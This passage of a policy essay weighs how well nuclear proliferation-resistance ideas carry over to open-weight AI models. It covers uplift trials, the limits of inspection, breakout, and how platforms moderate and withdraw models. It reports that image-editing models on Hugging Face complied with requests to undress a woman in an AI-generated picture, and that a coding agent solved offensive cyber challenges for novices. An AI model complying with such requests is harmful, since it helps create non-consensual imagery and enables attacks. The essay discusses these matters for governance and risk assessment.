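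The cybersecurity trial dated even faster, and a grade based on it would have been out of date before RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using models available in April. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, whereas the human participants had eight hours. The instructions were simple and required no real knowledge of hacking, and the total cost was less than $20.

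The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run before each release. This makes sense for a closed model, whose developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial goes badly. The author accepts that the proposal doesn't work for irreversible releases.

Misusers also adapt, and they don't have to follow a trial's rules. Active Site did not let participants study at home or ask others for help, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Someone determined to cause harm could practise for longer, find a more skilled partner, wait for a better model or switch to an easier method.

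In other respects, the trials were too easy. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, and nobody defended the systems in RAND's challenges. METR's author says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Records of real attempts could help to estimate the time, skill and money that misuse takes, but there are few. Zhang based the cost tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Evidence about expensive operations is so sparse that Zhang calls the top tier preliminary. Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases in an American dataset had usable information about planning time. To estimate the time cyberattacks take, Zhang relied on how long intruders stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. The median was 14 days in 2025, but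 this leaves out the time they spent preparing. The terrorist plots are also too old to give much idea of how far AI would have sped them up or reduced their cost.

Evaluators have to rely on expert judgement, as nuclear analysts do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested the accuracy of such judgement by asking 77 people to predict Active Site's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 16%. The groups were small, so their order could partly be luck, but knowing the laboratory work well clearly did not guarantee a good estimate.

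The same people's median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. In their judgement, making novices five times as successful would only roughly double the risk. By these estimates, a grader who assumed that danger rises in proportion to uplift would overstate the increase in risk.

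### The case for rough bands

An estimate that is too uncertain for a precise score can still be good enough for a rough band, if the differences between bands are larger than the likely errors. The Generation IV International Forum says that conclusions from its own broad categories are approximate but often useful.

The time, skill and cost of misuse can be estimated in cybersecurity. In the first trial, people using AI rarely completed RAND's harder challenges in eight hours, but a newer agent completed each of them in under an hour. Measurement error could hardly explain a change that large. Even if a task estimated to take fifty minutes really took twenty, a regulator would still learn that these tasks had become easy for novices.

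The biology trial supports a looser band. Its pooled estimate suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not raise success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which METR's author says had been a major point of disagreement. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak fell within a much narrower range.

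But that upper limit applies to one group of novices using one generation of models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Someone who already has those skills might also get more from a model than Active Site's participants did.

A useful band would therefore have to specify the actor, the task, the date, the tools, the model's version and whether its safeguards were working. For open weights, a regulator would need a separate band for each kind of actor it was worried about. Even then, wide bands would show a large jump in capability better than they would distinguish two similar releases. Narrower bands could distinguish them, but a small error in the estimate would more often put a model in the wrong band.

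## Whether resistance means much without inspection or recall

An estimate of how long misuse would take is most useful if somebody can use that time to stop it. Nuclear inspectors look for misuse and governments can respond to what they find, which is why two of the Generation IV International Forum's six measures concern detection. Nobody inspects the people who download a model's weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If barriers are valuable mainly because they give others time to act, a resistance grade may mean much less for an open-weight model than for a reactor.

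### How detection makes delay useful

The IAEA's inspection schedule roughly follows how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The forum's manual lists both:

| Material | Conversion time | IAEA verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds that have not been in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
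| The same, in compounds that have been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 1 year | 1 year |

Inspectors who check spent fuel every three months have a reasonable chance of noticing a diversion before a state finishes converting the material. They have less chance with plutonium metal, because the state could finish converting it well before the next monthly check.

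Even a modest delay can matter under this schedule. If a conversion took two months and inspectors checked every three, the state might finish before anyone looked. A design feature that stretched the work to four months would ensure at least one check before it finished, although the pathway would still rate only "low" for time on the forum's example scale.

Inspectors spend some of the time finding out whether anything is wrong. Material can get stuck in equipment, an operator can break a seal by accident, and a safety problem can delay an inspection. Inspectors therefore increase their checks as they find anomalies, so they can become more confident without watching every plant closely all the time.

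Inspection also seems to affect what states attempt. By 2014 the IAEA had found six countries in violation of their non-proliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they should have reported, and none had openly diverted declared material under inspection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). This fits the idea that inspection deters diversion, although nobody can know what the six would have done without it. Deterring diversion also shifts the problem to secret plants, which inspectors depend on satellite images, environmental samples and tips from governments to find. The IAEA had no numerical goals for detecting such plants, according to the forum's 2011 manual.

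Detecting a violation early gives governments time to respond, but they may not use it. More than a year after North Korea declared its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN Security Council had neither passed a resolution nor issued a statement condemning the country, according to an account published by the IAEA. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that the system would react quickly enough to a diversion and sees no consensus on how to treat suspected violators. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed a clearer line between weapons work and other nuclear activity, partly because it could give diplomats more time to settle a crisis.

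### Why weights have no obvious nuclear parallel

Nuclear controls can work even though much of the science is public. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues point out that information about weapon design is easy to copy but has often not been enough for a state to proliferate. A state also needs fissile material, so governments can control uranium and enrichment plants, much as they could track the chips that developers use to train leading models.

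Releasing weights undermines this approach. Someone with moderate skill in machine learning can run a downloaded model, which takes much less computing power than training one. Weights are as easy to copy as a weapon design, but they also contain the product of expensive training. The nuclear equivalent would be a blueprint that came with enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should set up controls before highly capable weights become widely available, and that developers need strong security against theft.

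This is a strong argument about controls on making models, but a weaker one about how hard a model is to misuse, because that depends on what else the misuse requires. A biological weapon still takes materials and laboratory work that the weights do not supply, so for that danger a model is closer to a design document than to enriched uranium. In a cyberattack the model can do much of the work itself, so the comparison with enriched uranium fits better.

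### What an evaluation covers once people change the model

A company that hosts a model can limit how much a customer uses it, investigate unusual activity, close an account or withdraw the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain point out that a developer loses these powers over a downloaded copy. Users can fine-tune the copy, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to tools. Others can then modify it further, and nobody has to test any version before using it. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original does not carry over to modified versions, and that the gap between what evaluators tested and what people run widens with each round of changes.

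Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem. A plant may not match its drawings, for example because the owner added an undeclared opening, and the forum's working group lists this as one reason detection is uncertain. But inspectors can return to the plant and compare it with the design, which they could not do for thousands of copies of a model on private computers.

Toh and Jain are right that tests of refusals describe only the version that the developer released. Their conclusion is less convincing for a worst-case evaluation, because a developer that fine-tunes its own model for harm is testing a version that others are likely to make later. The result is only a minimum for the harm a modified model could do, but a regulator can apply that minimum to every copy.

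### Breakout, the closest nuclear case

Nuclear analysts sometimes assess resistance without counting inspection, which is the best reply to the claim that resistance means nothing once a model's weights are released. In a breakout, the state no longer cares whether anyone detects it. The National Research Council's 2013 committee noted that analysts could assess this case by counting only intrinsic resistance and leaving out barriers such as nuclear safeguards. *Proliferation Resistance of a Hypothetical Sodium Fast Reactor* (Whitlock, Inoue and colleagues, 2012) studied an imaginary reactor and its fuel plant under an assumed breakout.

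The US PRO-X project deliberately leaves out inspection. Chirayath and colleagues define intrinsic proliferation resistance as the characteristics of a reactor, fuel plant or material that impede the production, extraction or use of weapons-usable material. They acknowledge that this departs from the IAEA's definition, which also counts extrinsic measures such as inspection. A grade based only on what is in a model's weights would therefore have a precedent in PRO-X.

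Breakout is another reason to be careful with such a grade. A state can change its plans once it stops hiding, and the forum's working group adds that the time available depends on whether the state chose its moment or acted because inspectors had unexpectedly caught it. Time, cost and technical difficulty are weaker barriers if the state would settle for a crude weapon. People who misuse open weights can also change their plans and lower their standards, so a grade for one pathway may not cover what they do.

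But a breakout is usually easier to notice than an attacker's download. A government that expels inspectors alerts other countries to what it might be planning, and they know where its reactors are. Analysts estimate "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, because other governments could use that time to respond. An attacker's download looks the same as a student's, so nobody knows when the time to respond has begun.

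A reactor also stays in one place. The Generation IV International Forum does consider the risk that a state could copy declared equipment in a secret plant. But the state would have to build or buy that equipment, and export control authorities and intelligence agencies monitor most of the nuclear components that are hard to make. Copying a model takes only a download and enough storage, and every copy works as well as the original.

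Open-weight models normally go without inspection from their first day, whereas nuclear planning treats breakout as an exception. PRO-X sets inspection aside to concentrate on what designers can improve, but its reactors would presumably still be inspected. INPRO's basic principle is that neither intrinsic features nor extrinsic measures are sufficient alone. *INPRO Methodology for Proliferation Resistance of Fast Reactors and Fuel Cycles* (Bojja and Scherer, 2025) lists five user requirements, including one on a state's commitments and one on how readily the IAEA can inspect. A publicly released model has no real equivalent of either, so by INPRO's standard its safeguards could not be enough, however well they survived fine-tuning.

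Delay could still be useful without detection if defenders used it to prepare. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may mainly affect when a capability spreads, and that society will need to use the delay to prepare. A model that resisted tampering for six months could likewise give software maintainers six months to repair flaws, even if they never learned who was trying to misuse the model. Current defences are usually quick and cheap to undo, so they provide far less time.

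### What developers and platforms can still do

Some extrinsic measures remain available around a release, although there is little evidence of how well they work.

The developer has the most control before it releases the weights. A staged release lets it monitor early users and cancel the weight release if something goes wrong, and the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team notes that identity checks can help it decide who gets access. But nobody appears to have measured how much harm Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 prevented. Staging also reveals only the misuse that people attempt while the developer is monitoring them, so an attacker can avoid detection by waiting for the weights.

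After release, researchers can try to trace a modified model to its source by comparing it with known models or looking for a watermark, an identifying pattern that the developer has hidden in the weights. The institute's team accepts that people can get around these techniques with some effort, but thinks they could be useful in the way fingerprints are. It expects the main difficulty to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them. Toh and Jain warn that attribution gets harder each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model.

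Tracing could help a platform find models derived from a dangerous one, but not the copies on private computers. Nuclear accounting has an advantage here because a missing item is evidence that somebody has taken it, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place.

Hosting platforms are the nearest equivalent to inspectors, since many modified models pass through them. The best evidence from 2026 concerns non-consensual sexual images, which Hugging Face's policies prohibit. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing apps by asking each one, in plain terms, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the top nine complied. Only 3% of the audited apps showed any sign of checking what they produced.

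Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* explains that these apps run on Hugging Face's own cloud service, so the company has much more control over them than over weights that people have downloaded. The failure does not seem mainly technical, since in August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found apps capable of producing such images. The problem extends to the models themselves. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that dozens were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which violates the site's content policy.

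Platforms sometimes remove models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, Hugging Face took down several models that could generate content of the Chinese president singing, but left up models that did much the same with Joe Biden. The removals were inconsistent, but they show that the company can act when it wants to.

None of these cases involves a language model with its safeguards removed, and no public report from 2026 appears to describe a platform taking down such a model for that reason. Platforms may have removed some without announcing it. They would also need a workable rule for which models to remove, and a model that refuses too little is much harder to define than a sexual image of a real person.

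A developer or platform that discovers a danger after release can stop offering the download. The UK AI Security Institute's team says this can still slow the model's spread, and that the developer can make the old model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement would probably attract ordinary users, but not someone who wanted the dangerous ability.

Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, shows how a withdrawal can fail. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to archive the models and reupload them to Hugging Face. The notice gave them time to do this, so a sudden withdrawal might have worked better. Fewer hobbyists would have room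 to store a frontier language model, but somebody could start sharing it again from a single surviving copy.
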